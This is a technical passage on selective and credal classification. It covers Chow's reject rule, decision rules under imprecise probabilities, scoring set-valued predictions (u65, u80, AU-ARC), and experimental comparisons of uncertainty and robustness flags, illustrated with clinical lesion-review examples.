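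The threshold depends on the rewards. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on teaching language models to abstain, examines a scheme that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for answering is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of being correct, so the threshold is 0.5. The paper criticizes the fixed reward for abstaining because it treats all questions as equally difficult. A clinic has a similar problem, because doctors may struggle with the same lesions as the classifier. If a lesion looks the same whether or not it is malignant, a second opinion may be worth much less than 0.8, and the patient needs a biopsy instead.

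Chow's rule is to abstain when the top probability is too low, whatever the reason, so an epistemic measure alone is the wrong guide to abstaining. Hofman and colleagues prove a matching result for curves that plot the average loss on the remaining predictions as more are rejected. They show that it is best to reject the predictions with the highest expected loss first. If the user only counts errors, the expected loss is 1 minus the top probability.

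In practice, the probabilities are estimates, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate for estimated confidence scores. But the rule doesn't require an exact probability. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that if the threshold is 0.8, the decision is to predict at both 0.88 and 0.96. An interval that lies entirely on one side of 0.8 is therefore enough to apply the rule.

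### When the interval contains the threshold

Now suppose the top class has a probability somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9. Predicting it earns between 0.7 and 0.9 on average, while abstaining still earns 0.8. Different rules give different answers:

| Rule | Value of predicting | Value of abstaining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.7 | 0.8 | abstain |
| Best case | 0.9 | 0.8 | predict |
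| Midpoint | 0.8 | 0.8 | tie |
| Maximality | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.8 | both remain |

Troffaes calls the worst-case rule Γ-maximin and the best-case rule Γ-maximax. *Introduction to the evclass package*, a guide to classification software, compares these two rules with a compromise between them on a problem where abstaining has a loss of 0.3. With two classes, the compromise uses the midpoint of the interval. Maximality keeps both options because predicting is better under some plausible distributions and abstaining under others.

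A credal set and a list of rewards therefore do not determine an action. The user also has to decide how much weight to give the unfavourable distributions when nothing shows how plausible each one is, which is called an attitude to ambiguity. The Hurwicz rule expresses this as a number w, the weight on the worst case. Predicting is then worth 0.7w + 0.9(1 − w), which exceeds 0.8 only if w is below 0.5.

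*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) separates rules that rank every option from rules that leave some options incomparable. Rules of the second kind can eliminate bad options, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) considers choosing among those that remain to be the hard part. One criterion it discusses is minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best option in hindsight. Here, minimax regret gives another tie, because predicting and abstaining could each fall short by up to 0.1.

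*Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models* (2021) defends the worst-case rule. It calls the best-case choice "naive" when the two rules disagree, because that choice ignores much of the uncertainty, and argues that there is no reason to move towards it by mixing the rules. This argument is persuasive when a patient could be badly harmed, but the worst-case rule has its own defects. Suppose abstaining earns 0.4 and the probability of malignancy is between 0.3 and 0.7. Predicting either class could earn as little as 0.3, so the rule abstains. Yet one of the classes always has a probability of at least 0.5, and choosing between them by coin toss would earn 0.5 on average under every plausible distribution.

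The option to abstain also changes which cases are doubtful. The table shows the four cases from earlier sections with the reward of 0.8.

| Case | Probability of class 1 | Credal output | Best action if abstaining earns 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 to 0.95 | class 1 | depends on the distribution |
| B | 0.48 to 0.52 | both classes | abstain |
| C | 0.30 to 0.80 | both classes | abstain |
| D | 0.93 to 0.97 | class 1 | predict class 1 |

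In B and C, the plausible models predict different classes, but abstaining is at least as good as predicting under all of them. In A, they all predict the same class, but predicting it is better than abstaining under only some of them. A clinic that can abstain should therefore apply the credal test to its actual options, including abstention, instead of only to the classes.

### Acting cautiously

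Some decisions call for caution even when neither flag is raised. Suppose that removing a harmless lesion has a loss of 1, leaving a melanoma has a loss of 20, and the probability of melanoma is between 0.02 and 0.10. The credal classifier returns benign, and the interval is narrow. But the expected loss is between 0.4 and 2 for leaving the lesion, and between 0.90 and 0.98 for removing it. Removing it is better under the worst-case rule, which compares the highest expected losses, while leaving it is better under the best-case rule, which compares the lowest.

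*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* separates two kinds of caution. One setting, α, determines which models count as plausible, and another, τ, determines how far the decision concentrates on bad outcomes under each model. With τ = 1, the method uses the ordinary expected loss and guards only against choosing the wrong model. If the clinic has to report a probability and is scored by logarithmic or squared-error loss, the cautious forecast is then the most uncertain distribution in the set. For the interval from 0.7 to 0.9, that forecast is 0.7. Applying Chow's rule to it leads the clinic to abstain, as the worst-case rule does.

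### When more data are worth collecting

Suppose one model gives the top class a probability of 0.7, another gives it 0.9, and the clinic could learn which is right. It would abstain if the first were right, earning 0.8, and predict if the second were right, earning 0.9. If both models are equally likely to be right, the clinic earns 0.85 on average with this information and 0.80 without it, so the information is worth 0.05.

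The same information is worth nothing under the worst-case rule, because the worst case is 0.8 with or without it. The same is true under the best-case rule, because the best case is 0.9 either way. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) therefore defines the value of information relative to a decision rule. Maximality and E-admissibility can leave several options open, so they don't give a single value until the user adds a way to choose among those options.

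If each interval is represented by two equally weighted models, one at each end, learning which model is right is worth 0.075 in case A and nothing in B, C or D. The zero-one measure, which leaves out the option to abstain, ranked C first and gave A a value of zero. A clinic that used that measure to decide where to collect data would choose C, although predicting there is no better than a review even under the more favourable model.

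These values are for information about the probabilities. A biopsy reveals the class itself, so it can be worth paying for in case B even though a better estimate of the probability is not.

### Scoring answers that contain several classes

Discounted accuracy is one way to judge how useful a prediction of several classes was. A prediction of k classes scores 1/k if it contains the true class and 0 otherwise. *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) derives this score from a betting game in which every bet must name one class. A classifier that returns k classes can bet on one of them at random. If the true class is among them, the bet wins with probability 1/k whichever class it is, and no other strategy guarantees a higher probability.

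Discounted accuracy gives no credit for being open about not knowing. With two possible diseases, a physician who always names both and one who tosses a coin both have an average score of 0.5. The score also puts credal classifiers at a general disadvantage. If an ordinary classifier always picks a class from the credal classifier's answer, the credal classifier scores higher only when those picks are worse than random choices from that answer.

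The physicians differ in how much their scores vary. The first always scores 0.5, while the second scores 0 or 1. A risk-averse person prefers the steady score, and Zaffalon and colleagues represent this preference by applying a concave utility function u to each score. For such a function,

expected utility ≈ u(average score) + ½ u″(average score) × variance,

where u″, the second derivative, is negative, so variation lowers the result. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), in *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, develop the approach further. Its two standard versions are u65, which gives a correct pair 0.65 instead of 0.5, and u80, which gives it 0.80. A single correct class still earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. The physician who names both diseases now scores 0.65 or 0.80, and the coin-tosser still scores 0.5.

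How much risk aversion is reasonable depends on whose interests count. Zaffalon and colleagues contrast a patient, who cares about one diagnosis, with an online trader, who cares about the total at the end of the day. Over many predictions, the coin-tosser's good and bad guesses average out, and the steady score's advantage shrinks towards zero. A hospital that only counts its correct diagnoses therefore has less reason to use u80 than a patient does.

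The choice of u(0.5) can decide which classifier scores higher. With two classes, a credal classifier outscores naive Bayes if naive Bayes is right on less than u(0.5) of the indeterminate cases. On a data set of chess endgames, Zaffalon and colleagues found that naive Bayes was right on 59% to 65% of the indeterminate cases, depending on the size of the training set. The credal classifier did slightly better with u(0.5) = 0.65, but naive Bayes would have done slightly better with 0.60.

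These utilities are closely related to Chow's rule. With two classes, returning both is equivalent to abstaining for a fixed reward, so u80 implies a threshold of 0.80 and u65 a threshold of 0.65. Plain discounting implies 0.50, so abstaining never helps. Under u65, a classifier given the true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 should return both classes, although it has no epistemic uncertainty. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a credal classifier has detected its own epistemic uncertainty. A fair comparison would let the ordinary classifier return several classes too.

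#### Choosing the reward for a set

Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, use a formula that covers sets of any size. A correct answer with k classes earns

(1 + θ(k − 1)) / k².

Setting θ = 1 gives discounted accuracy, 1.6 gives u65 and 2.2 gives u80. At θ = 3, a predicted pair of classes that includes the true one scores the same as predicting the true class alone.

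When the probabilities are known, the best answer always consists of the most probable classes, so a computer only has to sort the classes and compare one set of each size. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026) gives the running time as about K log K steps for K classes. Under u65, the best answer for the probabilities (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) is the first two classes, with an expected reward of 0.95 × 0.65 ≈ 0.62. For (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), it is the first class alone, because adding a second would lower the expected reward from 0.50 to 0.49.

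Lopes de Souza and colleagues find a user's θ by showing the results of two classifiers and asking which the user prefers. In one of their examples, the first classifier gives only the correct class in 80% of cases. The second does so in 65% and gives a pair containing the correct class in another 20%. The two classifiers score equally at θ = 2, where such a pair scores 0.75, so a user who prefers the second has a θ above 2. Each answer halves the range of possible values.

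Scores that depend only on the size of a predicted set don't account for which classes it contains. Lopes de Souza and colleagues suggest that if the true class is a car, someone might prefer a predicted set of three vehicles to one containing a car and an animal. These scores also treat all errors as equally serious. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) acknowledged that there was then no way to assess credal classifiers when some errors, such as missing a melanoma, are more serious than others.

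#### Scoring the credal set itself

Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, score the predicted probabilities instead of the returned classes:

score = distance to the truth + λ × non-specificity,

where lower is better. The distance is the logarithmic loss of the distribution in the set that gives the true class its highest probability. Non-specificity is the generalized Hartley measure, which for two classes is proportional to the width of the interval. The user chooses λ to balance accuracy against precision.

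If the true class has a predicted interval from 0.7 to 0.9, the score is 0.105 + 0.139λ, using natural logarithms. A single forecast of 0.8 scores 0.223, so the interval is better only if λ is below about 0.85. A set that contains every distribution scores λ log 2, and a forecast of 50% for each class scores log 2. The two scores are equal at λ = 1, and the set scores better when λ is lower, much as risk aversion favours the physician who names both diseases.

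The appendix to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* recommends a low λ for classifying crop diseases, where people can examine ambiguous images by hand. The framework's score measures accuracy by the distance from the most favourable distribution in a predicted set, so only the λ term penalises very wide sets. The score is used only to choose between models and does not change their predictions.

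### Setting a cut-off from validation data

An interval's width or a robustness value is not a probability of being correct, so a clinic cannot compare it directly with 0.8. It can, however, use labelled validation cases to find out how often predictions with similar values are correct. Suppose it has 1,000 such cases:

| Robustness value | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | 100 | 60% |
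| 0.05 to 0.10 | 150 | 76% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 250 | 90% |
| above 0.20 | 500 | 98% |

If a review earns 0.8, the clinic should review every prediction with a value below 0.10. This earns 915 in total, compared with 889 for predicting every case. The cut-off should depend on the accuracy within each group, not the average over all the predictions kept. With a cut-off of 0.05, the remaining predictions would be 92% accurate overall, but the 150 least robust of them would still earn less than reviewing them would.

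The clinic could instead set a target accuracy and review the fewest cases needed to reach it, an alternative Charoenphakdee and colleagues mention. A target of 98% would raise the cut-off to 0.20. Either result is uncertain, because the 76% comes from only 150 cases and the true figure could plausibly be between 69% and 83%.

The same procedure works for a spread measure, except that the clinic reviews the high values. It works badly if accuracy does not fall as the spread rises. For example, a cut-off on width alone would keep case B, whose prediction is wrong about half the time.

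#### Why the cut-off may fail after a shift

Validation data show how often predictions with a given score were correct under one distribution. Caprio, Sultana and colleagues note in *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) that the distribution often changes after deployment. The confidence, spread and robustness value for a lesion depend only on its features and the learned models, so they stay the same at a new hospital, but the share of correct predictions at each value can change.

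Suppose the classifier's probabilities are calibrated at the old hospital, where 6% of lesions are malignant, and the new hospital differs only in that 3% are. The odds of malignancy then fall by about half for every lesion. Predictions of malignant with a confidence of 0.85 will be right only 73% of the time, so a cut-off of 0.80 now lets through cases that a doctor should review. Predictions of benign at 0.75 will be right 86% of the time, so the same cut-off sends doctors cases they no longer need to see.

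Knowing how the data have shifted can help the clinic correct its cut-off. If the new hospital's share could be anywhere from 3% to 12%, as in the earlier registry example, the clinic would need a confidence of about 0.90 for either class to be sure of 80% accuracy. Without such knowledge, it needs labels from the new hospital, including for predictions it did not flag. If doctors see only the flagged cases, the clinic may never notice that its other predictions have become less reliable. In the validation data above, about 5% of the predictions kept were wrong. If doctors checked a random 100 of those kept at the new hospital and found 12 errors, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because a true error rate of 5% would produce 12 or more errors less than 1% of the time.

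## What the experiments show

If a flag works, a classifier should be wrong more often on flagged predictions than on the rest. The earliest experiments compare accuracy on flagged and unflagged cases, while most of the recent ones use accuracy-rejection curves.

### Accuracy on determinate and indeterminate cases

In 2008, Corani and Zaffalon tested naive Bayes and the naive credal classifier on 18 datasets. They trained both on half of each dataset and tested them on the other half, after deleting 5% of the feature values at random. The table gives the averages over 100 rounds of deletions per dataset.

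| Credal output | Share of cases | Accuracy of naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| One class | 91.1% | 83.2% |
| Several classes | 8.9% | 48.4% |
| All cases | 100% | 80.5% |

Naive Bayes was wrong on about half of the flagged cases and a sixth of the others. For 1,000 predictions, these averages imply about 46 errors among the 89 flagged ones and 153 among the other 911, so less than a quarter of the errors were flagged. The datasets with more than two classes had 8.8 classes on average. On these datasets, an indeterminate output contained an average of 2.6 classes and included the true one 84% of the time.

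It is harder to tell whether the credal output adds anything to the probability that naive Bayes already gives. Corani and Zaffalon point out that if the credal intervals all had the same width, a user could reproduce the two-class flag with a confidence threshold somewhat above one half. In practice the widths vary, because the number of similar training cases differs from patient to patient.

They therefore compared cases to which naive Bayes gave similar probabilities. In 62% of cases, naive Bayes gave the predicted class a probability above 90%. The credal classifier flagged only 1.5% of these as indeterminate, but naive Bayes was right on just 54% of the flagged cases, compared with 94% of the rest. The credal classifier can therefore catch confident mistakes that a confidence threshold would miss, although it catches few of them. Out of 10,000 predictions, about 93 would be both confident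 and flagged, and 43 of those would be wrong. About 370 other confident predictions would be wrong but not flagged.

The amount of training data heavily affected which predictions were flagged. With 67 training cases from SPECT Heart, a dataset of heart scans, the credal classifier's output was indeterminate whenever naive Bayes gave its prediction a probability below 75%. Naive Bayes did no better than guessing on those cases, so flagging them was justified. With 1,300 training cases from another dataset, about 40% of the predictions with a probability between 50% and 55% were determinate, so they were not flagged even though their estimated probabilities were close to chance.

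These comparisons show that the credal output contains extra information, but not that it flags errors better than confidence does. A test would reject the 8.9% of predictions with the lowest confidence and check whether accuracy on the rest was above or below 83.2%. If every prediction rejected by the credal flag had been an error, accuracy would have risen from 80.5% to about 88%, so the flag achieved roughly a third of the possible improvement.

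#### When the credal set allows for the wrong errors

Two further tests by Corani and Zaffalon show how much the results depend on what the credal set allows for. In the first, the classifiers predicted the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. The researchers deleted votes according to one rule in the training data and a different rule in the test data. Naive Bayes was right on 71.4% of the test cases, compared with 88.2% in cross-validation on the training data.

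When the credal classifier treated the votes as missing by chance, it returned a single class for every test case, so it flagged none of the errors. The more cautious version, which considers every possible value of a missing vote, returned a single class for 55.3% of the cases, and 99.2% of those predictions were right. It flagged the rest, and naive Bayes was right on only 37.1% of them.

The second test, on eucalyptus trees, had the opposite result. Naive Bayes was right on 62.4% of all cases but on only 60.1% of those where the cautious version returned a single class, so it must have done better on the flagged cases. The cause was one feature, the tree's vigour. Each class had at least one level of vigour that never occurred with it in the training data. When the feature was missing, the classifier had to consider those levels too, and the zero counts stopped it from eliminating any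 class. This happened in 35 cases in one test set. When the researchers limited the missing value to five of the seven levels, the classifier returned only the correct class in 32 of them.

### Credal sets and second-order distributions from the same networks

Studies of neural networks often compare a credal method with a Bayesian one that uses a different network, so a difference in scores may come from the networks. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in February 2026 by building the credal and Bayesian representations from the same predictions.

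The study measured the spread of the second-order distributions by mutual information, label-wise variance and a transport distance, which adds up how far the individual predictions lie from a central one. For the credal sets, it used the entropy gap, the generalized Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision. It covered 14 benchmarks and six ways of producing the predictions, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, with ten training runs of each.

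Some benchmarks tested selective prediction, in which the classifier declines the most uncertain cases, and scored it by AU-ARC. Others tested out-of-distribution detection and scored it by the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. The table shows results for eight of the benchmarks, averaged over all the networks.

| Benchmark | Lowest score | Highest score |
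|---|---|---|
| **Selective prediction** | | |
| Lymph node tissue, same hospitals as in training | 0.959 (entropy gap) | 0.963 (three measures tied) |
| Lymph node tissue, other hospitals and scanners | 0.961 (entropy gap) | 0.968 (transport distance) |
| Ships | 0.985 (entropy gap) | 0.990 (transport distance) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.976 (entropy gap) | 0.982 (transport distance) |
| **Out-of-distribution detection** | | |
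| Ships, against ships from other image collections | 0.852 (entropy gap) | 0.886 (Hartley) |
| Ships, against corrupted images | 0.793 (entropy gap) | 0.856 (Hartley) |
| CIFAR-10, against house numbers | 0.766 (mutual information) | 0.830 (Hartley) |
| CIFAR-10, against clothing | 0.847 (label-wise variance) | 0.880 (Hartley) |

Neither credal sets nor second-order distributions were better across all measures. The best measures for the two representations differed by only 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 selective prediction, whereas the Hartley measure and the entropy gap, both computed from the same credal sets, differed by 0.006. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the best measures for the two representations scored 0.830 and 0.817, while the entropy gap scored 0.780. For a user, the choice of measure therefore matters more than the choice between a set and a distribution.

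The entropy gap probably did badly because it is close to zero for predictions like case B, which are wrong about half the time.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why selective prediction separated the measures so little. All the measures rank the same predictions, so even when they reject different cases, accuracy on the rest can be similar. The classifiers were also accurate to begin with, which left little room for improvement. A formula makes the second reason precise. With many test cases and a classifier of accuracy a, a random ranking gives an AU-ARC of about a, and a perfect one gives

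a(1 − ln a).

For a classifier that is 95% accurate, a flag that does no better than chance scores 0.95 and a perfect flag scores 0.999, a range of about 0.05. A gap of 0.006 is about 12% of that range, but it still rarely changes what a user would do.

A consistent difference between measures can also be too small to be useful. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues ran significance tests between the measures for each type of network and subtracted each measure's losses from its wins. The transport distance had a net score of 28 out of a possible 30 and the Hartley measure had 20, but their average AU-ARCs were 0.9823 and 0.9822.

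The choice of network affected the scores more than the choice of uncertainty measure. On tissue from the training hospitals, the transport distance scored 0.977 with batch ensembles, whose members share most of their parameters, and 0.911 with Monte Carlo dropout. With deep ensembles, its score fell from 0.976 on the training hospitals to 0.962 on the new ones, so the ranking remained useful after a realistic distribution shift.

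The study doesn't test credal classifiers, although half of it is about credal sets. Wang and colleagues scored each credal set by its spread and did not check whether the set contained distributions that favoured different classes.

### Robustness values on artificial data

Detavernier and De Bock expected robustness values to do best where uncertainty is hard to estimate, such as with little training data or after a distribution shift. In 2025 they tested this on artificial data, which let them control the amount of training data and the shift. Their classification problem had three classes and four features, with 72 possible combinations of feature values.

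The test distribution was a mixture of 70% a distribution that satisfies the naive Bayes assumption and 30% a fixed random distribution, so the mixture violated the assumption. The training data came from a mixture of the test distribution and a second random distribution, which created a shift when the second distribution's weight was above 0. That weight was 0, 0.2 or 0.4, and naive Bayes was trained on 25, 50 or 100 cases. Each of the nine combinations of weight and training set size had ten random shifts, with ten training sets per shift and 1,000 scored test predictions per training set.

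With 100 training cases and no shift, the two robustness values did about as well as the five uncertainty measures. With fewer cases or more shift, the curves for the uncertainty measures fell further than those for robustness and varied more between training sets. The robustness curves dropped considerably only in the most extreme setting. Local robustness, which perturbs each part of the naive Bayes model separately, did slightly better on small training sets without shift. Global robustness, which perturbs the whole distribution at once, did better when the training sets were small and shifted.

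The experiment's design may have favored global robustness. In the naive Bayes part of the test distribution, each feature takes the typical value for its class with probability 0.85, so about 52% of the cases (0.85⁴) have all four typical values. The most common combinations of features are therefore mostly easy to classify. Global robustness is low for rare combinations, which works well on this problem but not necessarily on others.

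### Fourteen real datasets

In March 2026, Detavernier and De Bock repeated the comparison on 14 public datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. The tasks included predicting credit approvals, solar flares and whether a student would pass. They trained naive Bayes classifiers and generative forests on 60% of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

They then made the task harder for naive Bayes by training it on only 50 cases and replacing each feature value in the training data with a wrong one 20% of the time. Their paper reports AU-ARCs for each dataset, and the table below averages them over all 14.

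| Flag | Naive Bayes | Naive Bayes, 50 noisy cases | Generative forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.893 | 0.829 | 0.847 |
| Total uncertainty (entropy of an ensemble's average) | 0.896 | 0.834 | 0.879 |
| Epistemic uncertainty (mutual information) | 0.880 | 0.827 | 0.886 |
| Local robustness | 0.887 | 0.842 | 0.896 |
| Global robustness | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.861 |

With the full training data, local robustness had the highest AU-ARC for naive Bayes on 6 of the 14 datasets, more than any other flag, but its average AU-ARC was lower than that of ordinary confidence. The number of wins overstates how well local robustness did, because six uncertainty measures split the other eight datasets and because the count doesn't reflect how far behind it was on the datasets it lost. On SPECT Heart, for example, it scored 0.892 and confidence scored 0.946.

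With 50 noisy cases, local robustness was best on 9 datasets and had the highest average. It went from 0.007 behind confidence to 0.013 ahead. This is the clearest evidence on real data that robustness values improve relative to confidence when the model is worse, as Detavernier and De Bock predicted. However, the shift tested was random noise in every feature, and a ranking that withstands it may not withstand other shifts, such as a move to a hospital where a disease is rarer.

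For forests, local robustness had the highest average even with the full training data, and it was best on 7 datasets.

Global robustness did badly on some datasets. For naive Bayes on SPECT Heart, it scored 0.574, compared with 0.951 for aleatoric uncertainty (the average entropy of the ensemble's members). The formula for a perfect ranking implies that a flag can reach 0.951 only if the classifier is at least about 70% accurate, and a random ranking would then score at least about 0.70. Global robustness therefore ranked the predictions worse than chance, so naive Bayes was wrong unusually often on the predictions with the highest robustness values. SPECT Heart has 22 features, which give more than four million combinations even if each feature takes only two values, compared with 72 in the artificial problem. With so many combinations, how common one is may be only weakly related to whether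 its prediction is right.

#### How stable the winners are

An earlier version of the study gives an idea of how much these results depend on chance. In December 2025, Detavernier and De Bock tested naive Bayes on the same 14 datasets. Whether entropy or local robustness performed better changed between the December and March results on four datasets: breast cancer, lymphography, healthy aging and the smaller of two solar flare datasets. Local robustness performed better than entropy on 6 datasets in December and on 8 in March.

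The scores themselves changed even more. On heart disease, entropy scored 0.76 in December and 0.87 in March, while its lead over local robustness was about 0.01 both times. This dataset has only 297 cases, so the random split between training and test data probably explains most of the change. A difference of 0.01 on one dataset of this size is therefore weak evidence that one flag is better than another.

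### Combining the two rankings

Predictions with the same uncertainty often differ in robustness, so a combination might do better than either alone. In the March study, Detavernier and De Bock combined the rankings instead of the values, which are on different scales. If a prediction is in position nᵤ when they rank by uncertainty and nᵣ when they rank by robustness, its combined position depends on

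γnᵤ + (1 − γ)nᵣ,

where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, for example, a prediction that is the 10th most uncertain and the 90th least robust gets a score of 50. They chose γ for each dataset by finding the value with the highest AU-ARC on the training data, then adjusted it by cross-validation to reduce overfitting.

For naive Bayes, ranking predictions by aleatoric uncertainty gave an average AU-ARC of 0.894, and ranking them by local robustness gave 0.887. Combining the two gave 0.898. Combining aleatoric uncertainty with global robustness gave 0.897, although global robustness alone scored only 0.833. These gains over aleatoric uncertainty alone are small, but they suggest that even a poor flag can contain information that another lacks.

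The combination beat both of its parts on 4 of the 14 datasets with local robustness and on 8 with global robustness. With local robustness, it also tied for the highest score on 4 others, where γ was 1 and the combination was just the uncertainty ranking. Detavernier and De Bock write that the combination wins in most cases, which is true only if ties count.

The method's weak point was choosing γ. On one of the two student datasets, it chose γ = 1 when the best value for the test data was 0.01, and so lost the entire advantage of robustness. For forests with local robustness, it chose exactly 0 or 1 on 12 of the 14 datasets, which means using one ranking and discarding the other. The best value was strictly between 0 and 1 on 13 of the 14. Forests may fit their training data so closely that they make too few errors on it to show how to rank errors on new cases.

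### Accuracy at particular rejection rates

A clinic that can review one prediction in ten needs to know how accurate the rest are. In September 2026, Detavernier and De Bock reported accuracy at four rejection rates, averaged over 11 of the UCI datasets and ten random splits of each. They also tested two new local robustness values based on total-variation and chi-squared balls instead of contamination.

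These results also let us compare credal classifiers with spread measures at equal rejection rates, which researchers seldom do directly. Rejecting the 10% of predictions with the lowest robustness values gives the same result as using a credal classifier whose set is just large enough to flag 10% of the cases. The first column of results in the table shows local contamination interpreted in this way.

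| Model and rejection rate | Credal flag (local contamination) | Epistemic uncertainty | Total uncertainty | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 10% | 82.1% | 81.9% | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Naive Bayes, 25% | 85.1% | 84.7% | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Naive Bayes, 75% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Naive Bayes, 90% | 92.6% | 92.5% | 92.3% | 91.6% |
| Forests, 10% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 84.1% | 83.8% |
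| Forests, 25% | 86.2% | 85.7% | 86.5% | 85.3% |
| Forests, 75% | 89.7% | 89.9% | 88.7% | 84.2% |
| Forests, 90% | 90.2% | 91.7% | 87.8% | 81.4% |

For naive Bayes, the credal flag gave higher accuracy than epistemic uncertainty at every rate, but never by more than half a percentage point. Total uncertainty gave higher accuracy than both at the first three rates. On these datasets, accuracy depended little on whether the flag measured disagreement about the class or the spread of the probabilities.

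However, the comparison assumes that the user adjusts the set for each dataset until it flags the desired share of cases. The naive credal classifier instead fixes the number of imaginary observations. This perturbs the probabilities for a rare class more than those for a common one, so the classifier could flag different predictions.

For forests, the best flag changed with the rejection rate. Total uncertainty was best at 10% and level with the total-variation robustness value at 25%. Epistemic uncertainty was narrowly ahead at 75%. At 90%, it gave an accuracy of 91.7%, compared with 90.5% for total variation, the best of the robustness values. The 90% figures are based on few predictions, because the test sets had at most 500 cases. That leaves 50 or fewer after rejection, and about 13 for the smallest dataset, where one error changes accuracy by almost 8 percentage points.

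Averaged over all rejection rates, the flags performed similarly. For naive Bayes, the AU-ARC was between 0.877 and 0.884 for all nine flags. The chi-squared robustness value scored highest and the total-variation value lowest, but for forests the total-variation value scored highest. Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a best flag, but they note that robustness values have the practical advantage of needing only the one trained model, whereas the ensemble measures require training ten more.

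Counting wins again gave a different ranking from averaging accuracy. For naive Bayes at a 90% rejection rate, confidence was best or tied for best on 5 of the 11 datasets and the chi-squared value on 3, but the chi-squared value had the higher average accuracy, 93.1% against 91.6%.

#### Confident forests

In the confidence column for forests, accuracy should rise as less confident predictions are removed, but it is lower after removing the least confident 90% than after removing only 10%. Almost a fifth of the most confident predictions are wrong. This is probably because each group of cases at the end of a tree uses the unsmoothed class frequencies from the training data, so a group with two malignant lesions and no benign ones gives malignancy a probability of 1. Training more forests on resampled data exposes such cases, because different samples produce different groups.

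Lassance and De Bock's result is hard to reconcile with this one. They compared their odds-ratio metric with local robustness for generative forests on 15 datasets, most of which had continuous features and some of which had more than 40,000 cases. The odds-ratio metric ranked predictions better, and on one dataset local robustness was a poor guide to accuracy. With two classes, the odds-ratio metric ranks predictions exactly as confidence does, so confidence would also have beaten local robustness on the two-class datasets. More training data may have made the forests' probabilities more reliable, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

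### What AU-ARC rewards

Most of these comparisons rely on AU-ARC, which gives every rejection rate the same weight. The right-hand end of the curve, where few predictions remain, therefore counts as much as the left, although hardly anyone would reject 95% of a classifier's predictions. Suppose there are n predictions and one of them is wrong. If it is the k-th to be removed, it lowers the AU-ARC by

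[1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1)] / n.

With 100 predictions, the loss depends on the error's position as follows:

| Position of the error in the order of removal | Loss in AU-ARC |
|---|---|
| 10th | 0.001 |
| 50th | 0.007 |
| 99th | 0.042 |
| 100th | 0.052 |

An error ranked last lowers the AU-ARC about fifty times as much as one ranked tenth. But errors ranked 50th and 100th do equal harm in a clinic that reviews 20 of the 100 cases, since it reviews neither. Swapping the last two predictions can change the AU-ARC by 0.01, which is more than the gap between the best and worst of the nine flags for naive Bayes in the September study. Larger test sets and repeated runs reduce this effect, but several of the UCI test sets have fewer than 200 cases.

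This emphasis on the most trusted predictions suits some users, such as a clinic that wants to discharge only its safest 10% of patients without review. But the clinic would learn more from the accuracy at a rejection rate of 90% than from the area under the whole curve.

AU-ARC also cannot show whether an epistemic uncertainty measure is correct. Suppose a clinic sees two types of lesion equally often. It has seen thousands of the first type, exactly half malignant, and only three of the second, all malignant. The true malignancy rate for the second type is 95%. A correct measure of epistemic uncertainty is near zero for the first type and high for the second, so rejecting the most uncertain cases first removes the second type, and accuracy falls from 72.5% to 50%. Rejecting the least confident predictions first removes the first type, and accuracy rises to 95%. The epistemic measure therefore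 gets a worse AU-ARC than confidence does, even though it is correct.

A high AU-ARC for mutual information may mean only that mutual information is high where the classifier makes mistakes, whatever their cause. Out-of-distribution detection comes closer to testing whether the values reflect epistemic uncertainty, which should be higher for images unlike the training data. But the results depend on which unfamiliar images the researchers choose. With the same networks, label-wise variance did better than mutual information when those images were house numbers and worse when they were clothing.

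The types of model tested also limit how far the results apply. Detavernier and De Bock used at most 3,000 cases per dataset in their naive Bayes and forest experiments and removed all continuous features. Wang and colleagues used image networks with 18 and 34 layers, which are small by current standards, and did not include robustness values. Detavernier and De Bock consider image classification a promising next test for local robustness because distribution shift is common there, but they would first have to work out which parts of such a network to perturb.
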